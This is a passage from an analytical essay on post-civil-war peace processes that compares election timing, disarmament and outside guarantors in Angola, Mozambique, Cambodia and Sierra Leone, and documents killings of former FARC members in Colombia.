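The order of events partly explains the failure in 1992, because the early vote gave UNITA a reason to fight while it still had a good chance of success. But the order does not explain why UNITA had kept its army, and changing the order did not remove UNITA's reason for keeping it.

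### Mozambique waited

Mozambique's Frelimo government and the rebel movement Renamo signed a peace agreement in Rome on 4 October 1992, within days of UNITA's generals walking out of Angola's new army. The agreement called for elections within a year. In December, as Angola slid back into war, Boutros-Ghali told the Security Council that Mozambique should not hold elections until the parties had fully carried out the agreement's military provisions.

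In Mozambique, the UN delayed the election until October 1994 so that the armies could be disbanded first. Fighters had not started gathering in camps until the end of 1993. By the time of the vote, nearly all the soldiers due for discharge had gone home, but the new joint army meant to replace the old ones had less than half of its planned 30,000 troops.

Renamo's leader, Afonso Dhlakama, announced a boycott just before polling and dropped it within a day or so under foreign pressure. He then lost and accepted the result. Unlike Savimbi, he had few organized troops left to send into the field. This is consistent with the argument for holding elections after armies are disbanded, although the two cases also differed in many other ways.

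| | Angola, 1992 | Mozambique, 1994 |
|---|---|---|
| Time from agreement to vote | 16 months | 24 months |
| UN military presence | 350 unarmed observers | More than 5,000 armed troops |
| Discharges before the vote | 41 percent of the target four weeks before | Nearly complete |
| Joint army | 19 percent formed four weeks before | Less than half formed |
| Rebels' foreign sponsors | United States still sympathetic | South Africa no longer a reliable patron |
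| Rebels' own income | Diamonds | Little |

Donors also gave Renamo more than $15 million through a UN trust fund to turn itself into a political party. *Political Integration and Post-war Elections* (Tuncel, Manning and Smith, 2022) calls this support extensive and critical to the transition. The money gave Dhlakama something to lose by going back to war, because donors paid it over time and could stop. UNITA had its own money, so a similar offer would probably have meant less to Savimbi.

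Mozambique was also exhausted. Drought had made it hard for either army to feed itself, and with the end of the Cold War and apartheid, both sides had lost the sponsors that kept them fighting. Angola's parties lost sponsors in the same years, but the government could still fund itself with oil and UNITA with diamonds. If Renamo had been much better funded, it might have refused to send its men home, and the UN would then have had to choose between holding the election anyway and waiting indefinitely.

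Mozambique's eight extra months between agreement and vote were probably the least important difference from Angola. Angola could have delayed its vote until May 1993 and still had two armies. The delay in Mozambique was useful because the UN tied the vote to actual discharges of soldiers, and had troops on the ground and money for those who cooperated.

Postponing the vote helped Mozambique through its dangerous first election, but Renamo kept enough fighters and guns to use force again once it stopped trusting elections. It competed in them for two decades, while Frelimo kept power and manipulated votes, and then returned to arms in 2013. Tuncel and colleagues describe a low-intensity insurgency, which the two sides paused so that the 2014 election could go ahead. Renamo did better in that election, which seemed to reward its return to violence, and a new agreement followed in 2019.

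### What each order gives up

Cederman and his colleagues point out in their work on ethnic conflict that a country must hold an election at some point to become a democracy, so the choice is when to hold it.

Supporters of an early vote think peace needs a legitimate government. Until an election is held, either the old regime or a committee of armed men runs the country, and neither can settle land disputes or reform the police without the other side calling it a power grab. An early vote also gives rebels a reason to disarm, because a commander who wins seats has a stake in the government and no longer relies only on his fighters. Foreign money and attention also fade, so a country that waits three years may have to hold its first election without either.

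Postponing elections can help whoever already holds office. Alihodžić, Matatu and colleagues (2019) warn in *Timing and Sequencing of Transitional Elections* that during a long delay reformers can lose momentum and authoritarian regimes can regain strength. In Angola, postponement would have left the MPLA in sole charge of the state for longer. UNITA was losing support during 1992, so it might well have refused a delay even if the UN had proposed one.

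The case for disbanding armies before an election is that a losing party that has sent its fighters home will find it much harder to start a war soon after the vote, though it can still complain about fraud, go to court or boycott parliament. Waiting also gives civilians time to organize. In a vote held straight after a war, the best-known and best-organized parties are usually the armies that fought it, and people vote for whichever they think will protect them.

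Tuncel and colleagues studied 81 parties that former rebels formed between 1990 and 2020, and found that groups that missed the first post-war election rarely entered politics later. Of the parties that formed, 63 percent competed in every later legislative election, while about 12 percent returned to armed conflict at some point. This gives some reassurance to rebels deciding whether to disarm, since most such parties survive. But a vote held before the rebels have had time to register a party and find candidates could shut them out of politics permanently.

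Making the vote conditional on demobilization lets a party that expects to lose delay the election by keeping its troops. An incumbent gains most from this because it stays in government in the meantime. The condition works better if the parties share power until the vote, so that delay does not reward one of them, and if an outsider can say who caused the delay. Bicesse had neither. Mozambique had no interim coalition either, but its UN mission had far more influence over both sides.

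### What studies of many elections find

In *Time to Kill*, Brancati and Snyder (2011) collected data on all elections that followed civil wars between 1945 and 2008. They used matching, which compares early and late elections held in otherwise similar circumstances. For instance, a researcher might pair two countries whose wars both ended in a negotiated settlement with peacekeepers present, where one voted after a year and the other after four. If the countries that voted early return to war more often across many such pairs, how the wars ended is less likely to explain the difference.

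Brancati and Snyder found that holding elections soon after a war substantially raises the risk of another one, and that later national elections significantly reduce it. Whether a country held national or local elections first made no consistent difference. They describe two routes back to war. In the first, a former combatant loses the election and rejects the result, as UNITA did. In the second, which takes longer, a former combatant wins and governs so unfairly that its opponents take up arms again. This resembles what happened in Mozambique after 2009, although that country had held its election late.

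They also found conditions that make an early vote safer. Demobilization, peacekeeping and a decisive military victory leave the loser less able to fight, while power-sharing means the loser gives up less. Stronger courts and bureaucracies and lower corruption in the election year also reduced the risk. Over the long run, however, power-sharing can entrench former combatants in office and prolong wartime divisions.

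Matanock cites work by Thomas Flores and Irfan Nooruddin (2012) that also suggests later elections are less dangerous than ones held immediately after a war. She lists both pairs of researchers among those who find that post-war elections overall do not make peace more likely or longer-lasting. Delaying an election may therefore make it less dangerous without making it a cause of peace.

Joshi, Melander and Quinn (2017), in *Sequencing the Peace*, examined what has to happen before the first election. They followed comprehensive peace agreements between 1989 and 2012, recording which promises the parties had carried out and when. They used survival models, which estimate the risk that a peace will fail at each point, given that it has lasted until then. The election could help to keep the peace when the parties had already implemented accommodation measures, which give former enemies a secure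 place in the new order. Without such measures, peace was much more likely to fail after the vote. These findings shift attention from how many months have passed to what the parties have received.

That fits Angola better than the number of months alone does. When the vote was held, UNITA had a few hundred men in the police, a place in a largely unformed army and no share of the government. Another eight months under the same offer would have given it little more reason to accept defeat.

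Matanock's own study is about whether peace agreements let both sides run in elections. It covers 122 peace agreements and 388 civil conflicts. Conflict recurred after 40 percent of the settlements signed between 1975 and 2005. Clauses allowing both the rebels and the government to compete as parties were associated with an 80 percent increase in the chance that a settlement would produce lasting peace. The increase is relative, so if 45 of every 100 settlements without such a clause led to lasting peace, about 81 of every 100 with one would.

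Her explanation is that elections help outsiders enforce the deal. Elections have fixed dates and visible tasks, such as registering voters and admitting observers, so foreign governments can see when a party is cheating and hold back money when it matters. The parties know this and expect the same scrutiny at the next election. Many of these clauses also limit how much anyone can lose, for instance by reserving seats for particular groups, so the vote ratifies a bargain more than it opens a free contest.

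This is compatible with Brancati and Snyder, who studied the timing of elections. A settlement can promise both sides a place on the ballot and still delay the vote until after demobilization, as in El Salvador and Mozambique. Angola's agreement also let both sides run, but outsiders had little leverage over UNITA and had planned to withdraw the monitors right after the vote.

The 80 percent figure may partly reflect when the parties signed their settlements rather than the clauses themselves. No agreement before 1989 contained such a clause, but almost half of those signed since have. The end of the Cold War also cut off many rebels' sponsors and made the great powers more willing to send peacekeepers. Matanock attributes part of this period effect to the mechanism she proposes, in which the clauses help because outsiders became willing to get involved.

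### Why the easier cases may vote late

Election dates depend partly on how secure the peace already is. Organizers can wait a few more months for the remaining troops to go home if both sides are already demobilizing and a strong UN force is in place. When the truce is shaky, foreign governments may push for a quick vote so that they can declare success and leave. Brancati and Snyder (2011) found in *Rushing to the Polls* that outsiders often promote both precarious military stalemates and early elections. A country in such a stalemate would be at high risk of war whenever it voted.

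A late election also takes place only if the peace lasts until then. Suppose that 100 wars end, half in fragile settlements with a 40 percent chance of collapsing each year and half in sturdy ones with a 5 percent chance. Suppose also that elections do not affect these chances. Half the countries of each type vote immediately, and the rest plan to vote after two years.

About 37 percent of the countries that vote early go back to war within two years of the election. Of the 50 countries that planned to wait, only about 32 are still at peace by election day, and most of the others were fragile. About 25 percent of those that do vote return to war in the next two years. Late elections therefore look much safer, even though this example was constructed so that delaying the vote has no effect.

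Survival models can reduce this problem by measuring time from the end of the war and including countries whose peace failed before they voted. Matching helps account for differences that researchers can measure, such as the presence of peacekeepers. Neither method can easily account for whether a leader would accept defeat. Someone watching Angola and Mozambique in 1992 might have guessed that Savimbi was less likely to accept it than Dhlakama, but a dataset would have recorded both men the same way, as rebel leaders who had signed peace agreements.

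The bias can also make late elections look more dangerous than they are. Some elections are late because violence, ruined roads or a stalling government prevented an earlier vote, and those countries are harder cases than average. Organizers also sometimes hold elections early because they expect no trouble, as the United States did in Angola.

The finding on accommodation has a similar weakness, since parties that carry out their promises before the vote may be the ones that would have kept the peace anyway. But in a civil war, carrying out these promises also changes what a party can do afterwards. A government that has put former rebels in command of army units will find it harder to attack them after winning the election, whatever its reasons for appointing them.

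## Outside forces that protect the disarmed and act against defaulters

A rebel leader given command of part of a new army can protect the people he used to lead only once that army exists. In the hypothetical case of 6,000 rebels and 10,000 soldiers, the rebels are exposed from month 3 until a mixed army forms in month 9. Usually, only foreign troops can protect them during those six months.

### What a guarantee has to supply

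If each foreign soldier is worth one rebel, holding the government's advantage at the danger line of three to one takes 334 foreign soldiers at the end of month 3 and 3,334 by month 6, when the last rebels disarm. A force that lands in month 5 leaves the rebels exposed for two months, however large it is. The foreign force must also stay until the mixed army is in place, even if that army is late.

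The government must also believe that the foreign troops would fight. Suppose it would gain 60 from an unopposed attack and lose 40 if the troops resisted, while continued peace is worth 9 to it. It will hold back only if it thinks they are at least 51 percent likely to resist. Angola's 350 unarmed UN observers could have reported an attack, but nobody expected them to stop one.

The UN secretary-general, Kofi Annan, set similar conditions in May 2000, when members of the Security Council wanted to let a failing mission in Sierra Leone impose peace. He did not object in principle, as long as governments supplied the means and had the will to sustain the effort (United Nations, 2000). Otherwise, he warned, a stronger mandate would raise false hopes and put more lives at risk.

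### Three responses to a default

When one party stops disarming, the guarantor can suspend the process for everyone, continue without the defaulter, or compel the defaulter to comply.

Suspending disarmament protects compliant parties from giving up more weapons while a rival keeps its own, but it also lets any party block the peace process by refusing to disarm. Continuing without the defaulter prevents this, but is safe only if the remaining parties and the foreign troops still have enough strength to hold off an attack. Compelling the defaulter to disarm can complete the process, but it requires a much stronger force than supervising voluntary disarmament does.

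### Cambodia suspended disarmament but held the vote

Cambodia's four warring factions signed a peace agreement in Paris in October 1991 under which the United Nations would gather their troops in camps, disarm them and then hold an election. The mission, UNTAC, was the largest the UN had ever attempted, with a planned 16,000 soldiers and a cost of $2 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times (1992).

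Cantonment began on 13 June 1992 and was due to take four weeks. Peace Accords Matrix gives the results on 10 July, from an estimated 200,000 troops:

| Army | Troops in camps |
|---|---|
| State of Cambodia, the government that Vietnam had installed | 9,003 |
| Royalists | 3,187 |
| Khmer People's National Liberation Front | 1,322 |
| Khmer Rouge | 0 |

The Khmer Rouge, the communist movement whose rule in the 1970s had killed well over a million people, also kept peacekeepers out of its territory. It said Vietnamese forces were still in the country, according to Peace Accords Matrix's *Cease Fire*, and it seized six villages in July. Scholars disagree about whether the Khmer Rouge was afraid or had never meant to disarm. Either would have made the other three factions wary of disarming further.

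Later that month, the UN Security Council (1992) noted that those three factions had agreed to proceed without the Khmer Rouge. They kept sending troops to the camps, and by November about 55,000 had arrived, roughly a quarter of the country's soldiers. But each new arrival weakened the armies facing the Khmer Rouge, and the UN in effect suspended the process. It let many of the men already in the camps go home to farm.

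The UN suspended disarmament because it would have been dangerous to continue without the Khmer Rouge. It went ahead with the election, which the Khmer Rouge could disrupt but not prevent. Seasonal rains made a long delay difficult, so the UN registered voters wherever it had access and held the vote in May 1993 without the Khmer Rouge. About 90 percent of registered voters took part.

This left the other armies able to defend themselves, but also left the State of Cambodia's army largely intact. UNTAC succeeded in holding an election, and the royalists won the most seats, but they had no way to make the losing party's army obey them. The ruling party, which still controlled most of the soldiers and officials, disputed the result and obtained an equal share of power. In 1997 its leader, Hun Sen, drove out his royalist co-prime minister by force. The Khmer Rouge lost its place in national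 politics and fought on until its last units surrendered in the late 1990s.

### What the Lomé Accord gave the rebels first

Sierra Leone's Revolutionary United Front (RUF) began its war in 1991 with help from Charles Taylor, later the president of Liberia. It paid for the war partly with diamonds and became notorious for cutting off civilians' hands. By 1999 the elected government depended on ECOMOG, a mostly Nigerian force sent by West African states, and on local militias called the Civil Defence Forces. The main remaining faction, the AFRC, was made up of soldiers who had overthrown the government in 1997 and joined the rebels.

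The government and the RUF signed a peace agreement in Lomé, Togo, on 7 July 1999. The agreement, reproduced in USIP's *Peace Agreement* (1999), gave the government 14 days to remove legal barriers to RUF members holding office, and 30 days to take the legal steps for the RUF to become a party. The RUF would receive four cabinet posts, including a senior one such as finance or justice, and four deputy ministries. Its leader, Foday Sankoh, would chair a new commission in charge of diamonds and gold and have the status of vice president. Sankoh and all the fighters would receive a pardon. *Negotiating Peace in Sierra Leone* (2023) records that the UN held that the amnesty did not cover genocide, crimes against humanity or war crimes.

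Disarmament would begin within six weeks, as a neutral force of UN observers and ECOMOG troops deployed. The RUF was therefore due to receive much of its political reward before giving up many weapons. This made the rebels less vulnerable but the government more so, because it would be sharing power with an enemy that still had an army and held the main diamond fields.

Togo, the UN and three other organizations signed Sierra Leone's 1999 Lomé agreement as "moral guarantors", but the agreement did not commit any of them to use force if a party defaulted. The closest thing to a real guarantee was ECOMOG, the West African peacekeeping force. The parties agreed to link its withdrawal to the gradual deployment of a rebuilt national army.

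### Peacekeepers who arrived late and expected cooperation

The Security Council created a peacekeeping force, UNAMSIL, in October 1999, two months after disarmament was due to begin. The unity government took office that autumn, but the United Nations (1999) still called the overall situation "precarious" in December. By the end of that month, only 3,938 of an estimated 45,000 fighters had reported to the camps, according to The Sierra Leone Web, an online archive of news and documents.

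Nobody could reliably check accusations either. When Sankoh complained in 1999 that a pro-government militia had attacked two villages, a UN spokesman could not comment because the UN had no observers there, according to Peace Accords Matrix's *Lomé Peace Agreement*.

In January 2000 rebels took weapons from Kenyan and Guinean peacekeepers. The UN set up an inquiry and recovered three armoured vehicles, but most of the other equipment was still missing in May. The RUF had learned that it could disarm peacekeepers with few consequences.

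The United Nations (2000) reported that 24,042 fighters had disarmed by 15 May, but only 4,949 of them came from the RUF. They surrendered 10,840 weapons, fewer than one for every two fighters. The RUF complained that none of its members had received posts in state companies or embassies, and that outsiders cared more about its guns than about the promises made to it. The UN blamed the RUF for most of the delay but accepted that the programme was slow. Allowances for disarmed fighters had arrived late, and donor funding was $19 million short of the year's budget.

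The crisis began at Makeni, a northern town where the UN had opened a camp that met the RUF's demands for better facilities. Only ten RUF fighters came forward voluntarily. On 1 May the local RUF commander demanded that the UN hand over five of them, with their weapons, and an observer who had processed them. The UN refused, and his men seized seven UN personnel. The UN thought its preparations to send troops to Koidu, the centre of the RUF's diamond mining, might also have helped provoke the attack.

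The last ECOMOG troops left Sierra Leone the next day. The national army that should have replaced them barely existed, because the plan to rebuild it had only got as far as assessing officers. The RUF attacked UN posts in several towns and captured most of a Zambian battalion sent to reinforce them. The RUF captured about 500 peacekeepers in all, according to Global Policy Forum, an organization that followed the UN's work. Some UN troops fought their way out after days under siege, but others abandoned a key road junction because they ran out of ammunition.

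Disarmament had made militiamen and former soldiers more vulnerable to the RUF. The international force meant to protect them needed their help, and they took up arms again to defend the capital, Freetown.

UNAMSIL had over 9,000 troops when the attacks began, but the UN had sized the mission on the assumption that the parties would cooperate. The peacekeepers had also spread across rebel territory in groups that the RUF could surround one by one.

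### How disarmament started again

British troops landed in Sierra Leone on 7 May 2000, officially to evacuate British citizens and others for whom Britain was responsible. They secured the airport and western Freetown, which freed UN troops to defend the roads to the capital. The United Nations called their arrival pivotal. Britain later trained and equipped Sierra Leone's army. The UN raised its own force to 17,500, but this took time, partly because India and Jordan decided in the autumn to withdraw their troops.

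Pressure on the RUF grew in other ways. Sankoh was captured on 17 May, after his bodyguards fired on a crowd protesting outside his house. In July the Security Council banned imports of Sierra Leonean diamonds that lacked a government certificate. In March 2001 it threatened to ban Liberian diamond exports and travel by senior Liberian officials unless Taylor stopped supporting the RUF, and it imposed both bans on 7 May. Guinea's army inflicted heavy losses on RUF fighters who had raided across the border.

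The RUF's new leaders signed a ceasefire in Abuja, Nigeria, on 10 November 2000 that allowed UN troops to deploy throughout Sierra Leone, including the diamond areas, according to The Sierra Leone Web (2000). The parties met again in Abuja in May 2001 and agreed that the RUF and the Civil Defence Forces should disarm simultaneously. The RUF also promised to return the peacekeepers' weapons, according to UN News' *Major players in Sierra Leone peace process review ceasefire accord*.

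*Meeting of the Joint Committee on Disarmament, Demobilisation and Reintegration* (The Sierra Leone Web, 2001) gives the details. Each side would tell the UN how many fighters and weapons it had in each place. Both would disarm in the same district at the same time by a fixed deadline, after which the authorities could cordon off areas and search for weapons. Fighters would spend at most four weeks in camp. The first district was Kambia, on the border with Guinea, between 18 and 28 May, with work in neighbouring Port Loko starting in the same period.

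This arrangement addressed the danger many fighters faced. The RUF and the militias were still fighting in the east, so an RUF fighter who gave up his rifle had most to fear from the militia in the next village. If both groups disarmed together, with UN troops nearby, neither gained much local advantage. Each still had armed men in other districts and could refuse to disarm them if the first round of disarmament went badly.

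The Sierra Leone Web reported that 3,348 fighters disarmed in ten days. The militias had declared 1,085 fighters in the two districts, but 2,260 turned up. The militias may have undercounted, or the benefits may have attracted people who had not fought. The RUF also returned many weapons it had taken from peacekeepers and released about 600 abducted children, according to the UN Security Council (2001). The national army then moved into Kambia for the first time in four years.

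The table shows the number of fighters who disarmed before the crisis and after the count restarted in May 2001.

| Period | Total | RUF | Civil Defence Forces | AFRC and former army |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 15 May 2000 | 24,042 | 4,949 | 9,038 | 10,055 |
| 18 to 28 May 2001 | 3,348 | 1,088 | 2,260 | 0 |
| 18 May to late June 2001 | 6,342 | 2,004 | 4,210 | 128 |
| 18 May 2001 to early January 2002 | 42,132 | 16,620 | 25,314 | 198 |
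| 18 May 2001 to completion | 47,076 | 19,183 | 27,695 | 198 |

The late June figures come from a United Nations briefing to the Security Council, the January ones from UN News' *Sierra Leone* (2002), and the final ones from the Peace Accords Matrix.

The government's side caused some of the delays. In Kono, a diamond district, militiamen would not take orders from their national coordinator, Sam Hinga Norman, who they said had long ago stopped supplying them. They insisted on hearing from their local chiefs, according to The Sierra Leone Web's *July 2001* (2001). Elsewhere, Norman told militia commanders to disarm the next day or face criminal charges.

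The eastern districts of Kenema and Kailahun were the last to disarm. The RUF slowed its disarmament there in December, which made Annan question its intentions, according to UN News' *UN deployment leads to more security, economic revival in Sierra Leone*. According to a report republished by Global Policy Forum (2002), fighters in parts of the east stopped disarming after clashes in the diamond areas and resumed only after a local deal to end illegal mining. The organizers moved the final deadline to 5 January 2002. On 17 January, a committee of the government, the RUF and the UN declared disarmament complete (The Sierra Leone Web, *Communique*, 2002).

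Including earlier phases, 75,490 fighters disarmed and the UN collected and destroyed 42,330 weapons, according to UNAMSIL's *Thousands of Ex-Fighters Disarmed and Reintegrated* (2005). That is about 56 weapons for every 100 people. The children among them did not need to bring a gun, and crews shared the heavier weapons. But some fighters probably kept rifles, and the joint committee acknowledged that weapons outside the programme might still be in circulation.

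### What made the RUF disarm

All these pressures built up within about a year, so no one can confidently separate their effects. British intervention probably did most to save the UN mission and may have saved the government. But the new disarmament programme began a year after the British landed, so their arrival alone cannot explain it.

The RUF probably disarmed because its prospects had worsened if it kept fighting, not because it was offered better political terms. It had been offered much more at Lomé, and by May 2001 its leader was in prison and it had lost its place in the government. Its supplier in Liberia was under sanctions, Guinea had defeated its raids, and it faced a stronger government army and a UN force that it could no longer easily push aside. I think the combination of these pressures mattered more than any one of them, although the halt in December suggests that diamonds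 still gave some fighters a reason to hold out.

The sanctions and military pressure gave the RUF a reason to disarm, but the new timetable probably mattered as well, because it made disarming safer. The Lomé agreement had also required the militias to disarm, but not district by district alongside the RUF, as the new timetable did. The militias made up more than half of those who disarmed after May 2001. If they had kept their guns, RUF fighters would have had good reason to keep theirs, even with 17,500 peacekeepers in the country.

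The UN rarely took weapons from the RUF by force. Outsiders compelled the RUF to disarm mainly by making war less attractive, then negotiated the handover. This was still expensive. The disarmament programme cost $36.5 million, but the peacekeeping force cost roughly $700 million a year at its peak. UN troops began to leave only in September 2002, after an election that May, and were still gradually withdrawing the following year (United Nations 2003). Peacekeepers, civilians and fighters had also died in the renewed fighting.

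A UN-backed court later sentenced Issa Sesay, who had led the RUF through disarmament, to 52 years in prison for war crimes and crimes against humanity. It also indicted Norman, who died before its judgment. The victims had a strong claim to justice, and the UN had never accepted an amnesty for such crimes. But a commander in another war might conclude that disarming would put him in prison, so a guarantor that wants him to disarm would have to say in advance which promises it can keep.

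### No outside force can compel a great power

By the end, the UN had nearly one peacekeeper in Sierra Leone for every RUF fighter who disarmed. The RUF had no air force, and its main foreign ally, Liberia, was a small, poor state that depended on exports. China has about two million active troops and the United States about 1.3 million. No coalition could send a proportionate force against either country, and both could retaliate with nuclear weapons.

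Each of the Security Council's five permanent members can veto any decision to use force or impose sanctions, including one against itself, so the Council cannot authorize either against a permanent member that objects. A party to a dispute has to abstain only when the Council votes on peaceful settlement.

If the United States or China broke an agreement to limit AI computing power, the other parties could suspend their own cuts or continue without the defaulter. Continuing would be risky for the defaulter's rival, as it was for the Cambodian factions facing the Khmer Rouge. Suspension would protect the rival better if it could quickly restart the data centres it had shut down. Other states could also restrict the defaulter's supply of chips or manufacturing equipment, similar to the pressure on the RUF's diamonds, but a great power can build its own supply chain and retaliate. The parties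 could not rely on a guarantor to restore the balance, so each would need to keep enough computing power to protect itself or be able to recover it fast enough.

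## Protecting ex-combatants after the weapons are gone

Ex-combatants can remain vulnerable for years after they disarm, because when their group dissolves they lose its protection against everyone, not only against the rival that signed the peace agreement. The agreement's timetable usually treats the group as a single party that becomes safe once its rival has kept its promises, so it can overlook this risk to individuals. In Colombia, the Revolutionary Armed Forces of Colombia (FARC), a Marxist guerrilla army founded in 1964, disarmed in 2017. The government did not go back to war against those who disarmed, but attackers have since killed about 500 of them.

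### The handover of 2017

The government and the FARC signed their final agreement on 24 November 2016, and its timetable started on 1 December. The fighters had 30 days to gather in camps, most of which were in remote areas where they had fought. Both armies had to stay out of a one-kilometre-wide strip around each camp. Unarmed UN observers would then collect the fighters' personal weapons in three batches.

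| Step | Due | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Fighters gather in the camps | 31 December 2016 | Most arrived by mid-February 2017 |
| First 30 percent of weapons | 1 March 2017 | 7 June |
| Next 30 percent | 31 March | 13 June |
| Last 40 percent | 30 April | 26 June |
| UN finishes collecting weapons | 30 May | Containers left the camps on 15 August, and work on hidden stores went on into September |

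The delays were mostly practical. The government built the camps late, and many had no kitchens, toilets or clean water when the fighters arrived. At the end of May the parties extended the deadline by 20 days, and the UN then collected nearly all the personal weapons in under three weeks. Handing over the weapons in portions was meant to let each side test the other over two months, but they had hardly any time to learn from the first portion before the last was due.

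By 26 June about 7,000 FARC fighters had handed in 7,132 weapons, roughly one each, whereas Nepal's Maoists had registered about one weapon for every six fighters. The total rose to 8,994 as the UN emptied stores that the FARC had disclosed. Infobae's *Así va la ejecución del acuerdo de paz tras 10 años* (2026) reports that more than 14,100 people were disarmed and over 37 tonnes of war material removed. The number of people is much larger than the number in the camps because it includes prisoners and militia members who had lived among civilians.

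In return, the FARC could become a legal party with ten guaranteed seats in Congress for eight years. Its members would receive help with land and income, and those who confessed to their crimes and compensated their victims could avoid prison. But the group had little left to withhold if the government was slow to keep its promises. In the last week of June, one of its negotiators, Jesús Santrich, went on hunger strike with imprisoned members to demand releases under an amnesty law that Congress had passed six months earlier.

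### The party that both sides remembered

The FARC had tried legal politics before, when it helped found a party called the Patriotic Union during a ceasefire in 1985. Over the following years, paramilitaries, drug traffickers and members of the security forces killed or abducted thousands of the party's members. The dead included two presidential candidates, Jaime Pardo Leal in 1987 and Bernardo Jaramillo in 1990. Colombia's peace tribunal later counted 5,733 people dead or missing. In a judgment published in January 2023, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights held the Colombian state responsible for the party's extermination because its agents had taken part in the killings and tolerated others.

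The FARC still had its army, so this was not a case of disarming too early. Its fighters could not protect unarmed councillors and candidates in the towns, and their existence probably put those politicians in more danger, since enemies could call them guerrillas in disguise. The murder of a leader does not always restart a war. Another rebel group, the M-19, disarmed in March 1990, and a gunman killed its leader, Carlos Pizarro, seven weeks later while he was running for president, but the group kept to its agreement. One of its former members, Gustavo Petro, became president in 2022.

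With this history in mind, the negotiators wrote many protections into the 2016 agreement. A national commission would design a policy for dismantling the armed groups that threatened former fighters, and a special unit of prosecutors would investigate attacks. The state would provide bodyguards, including some former FARC members, and an early-warning system.

These promises took much longer to carry out than the disarmament. The agreement had set dates for handing over each portion of the FARC's rifles, but the government adopted the policy for dismantling armed groups only in 2024, according to a United Nations report (2026), and former fighters waited eight years, until 2025, for a protection plan. By June 2026, seven of Colombia's 32 departments and 11 of its more than 1,100 municipalities had adopted that plan, and the United Nations (2026) listed funding among the main obstacles.

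### How many have died

The UN Verification Mission's latest report, which runs to 26 September 2026, counts 501 killings of former FARC members since the agreement, 185 attempted killings and 56 forced disappearances, according to Infobae's *La ONU critica la falta de detalles del gobierno colombiano* (2026). Colombia's Ombudsperson, the state's human rights monitor, has a separate count of 521. The rates in the table assume a constant 14,100 former members, and the figures up to 2025 come from a United Nations summary (2026).

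| Year | Killings | Per 1,000 former members |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 33 | 2.3 |
| 2018 | 65 | 4.6 |
| 2019 | 80 | 5.7 |
| 2020 | 77 | 5.5 |
| 2021 | 55 | 3.9 |
| 2022 | 51 | 3.6 |
| 2023 | 48 | 3.4 |
| 2024 | 33 | 2.3 |
| 2025 | 45 | 3.2 |
| 2026, to 26 September | 13 | 0.9 |

About one in 28 former members has been killed, or one in 26 using the UN's rounded figure of 13,000 signatories. An average of 54 were killed each year between 2017 and 2025, or roughly 380 per 100,000 former members. Colombia's national homicide rate in 2017 was 24.8 per 100,000, according to Truth Commission data in Alzate's *Defensoría advierte que casi 500 firmantes han sido asesinados* (2026). Former members were therefore about 15 times as likely to be murdered as other Colombians.

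That multiple overstates the effect of having belonged to the FARC. Most former members are men, and many live in violent rural areas, where men face a much higher risk than the average Colombian. Former members are also almost certainly at lower risk than they were during the war. In the mid-2000s the army reported killing well over a thousand guerrillas a year, though some of the dead were civilians whom soldiers had murdered and dressed as rebels. Disarming probably made most FARC members safer, but that is unlikely to reassure those who expected the danger to end.

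The killings are concentrated in a few areas. In 2025, half took place in the departments of Antioquia, Cauca, Valle del Cauca and Norte de Santander, where they were mainly in the Catatumbo region on the Venezuelan border. Verdad Abierta (2021) cites a UN finding that 72 percent of the killings up to December 2020 occurred in rural parts of municipalities the agreement had singled out for development.

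### Why it was dangerous to stay

During the war, the FARC taxed coca, settled disputes and kept competitors out of the areas it controlled. When its fighters left for the camps, the state often arrived too late or not at all, and anyone strong enough could take the land and income. The head of the UN mission told the Security Council in April 2025 that these areas had "enjoyed a period of hope" after the handover, but that some had then steadily worsened as armed groups arrived, according to Global Issues' *Colombia* (2025). AP's *Human rights situation in Colombia is backsliding, UN warns* (2026) describes rebels and traffickers fighting over territory the FARC had abandoned.

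The groups competing for this territory were the Clan del Golfo, a criminal organization with paramilitary roots that also calls itself the AGC; the National Liberation Army (ELN), a rival guerrilla movement; and dissidents, meaning FARC units that had refused to disarm or had later rearmed. By November 2026, dissidents were present in 372 of Colombia's 1,103 municipalities and the Clan del Golfo in 468, according to ABC Color's *Más de un tercio de Colombia, en alerta* (2026).

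A former guerrilla knows the trails, the coca buyers and the hiding places, which makes him a useful recruit for a group that wants the area and a threat if he helps its rival. The United Nations reports that armed groups press former fighters to join them, extort money from their farms and businesses, and drive them from their homes. A former fighter who refuses to join one group may also have no protection from others.

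Juan Fernando Amaya died in Ituango, Antioquia, on 12 July 2017, 16 days after the FARC finished handing in its personal weapons. Two men who said they belonged to the AGC stopped him on his way to a nearby village and shot him, according to *Base de datos dinámicas de la violencia*, a list of killings in the department. The reintegration areas that replaced the camps were not always safe. In October 2019 a masked gunman killed Alexander Parra, a guerrilla for 30 years, inside the Mesetas reintegration area. It was the first such killing in one of these areas, according to InSight Crime. By the end of 2025, six of the areas had moved for security reasons.

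Early evidence on suspects also points mainly to armed groups. When Colombia's prosecutors had counted 63 killings, they said they had clarified 26. Their list of suspects included FARC dissidents 15 times, the AGC seven times, other criminal groups and private individuals five times each, and the ELN four times, according to Colombia Reports' *Six soldiers killed in southern Colombia guerrilla attack*.

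A Rosario University study found that 238 killings of former FARC members took place in former FARC territory and did not follow general homicide rates, according to Colombia Reports' *How Colombia’s failing security is killing FARC members* (2020). This makes ordinary crime an unlikely explanation. *La violencia contra exguerrilleros de las FARC-EP desde una perspectiva territorial (2016-2020)* compared 194 killings across departments and found a strong correlation between the number of killings and its measures of danger, which were highest in rural departments on the country's periphery. But departments are large, and former fighters and armed groups tend to live in the same ones, so the correlation would be high even if only a few local disputes caused most of the deaths.

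### Did the government break its word?

The Colombian state shares the blame with third parties, because it had promised protection and often knew where the danger was. The Ombudsperson found that 67 percent of the 521 killings occurred in municipalities where an official warning about the risk to former fighters was in force, according to La Opinión's *67% de los homicidios de firmantes ocurrió en municipios con alertas tempranas* (2026). Her office also reviewed the response to these warnings in 38 reports, rating compliance low in 30 of them and high in none.

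The 67 percent figure does not show how many deaths the state could have prevented, because the warnings cover the most dangerous places, where most of the killings would happen even if officials responded well. The compliance ratings are stronger evidence against the government because they measure what officials did. In January 2022 the Constitutional Court declared an "unconstitutional state of affairs" in the protection of former fighters. Colombian courts use this finding when rights violations and institutional failures are so widespread that separate rulings for each victim would not fix them. According to El Espectador's *El Gobierno debe implementar el Acuerdo de Paz porque es su obligación* (2026), the Ombudsperson's ten-year review put compliance with the warnings at 51.57 percent, and the Ombudsperson said this reinforced the court's declaration.

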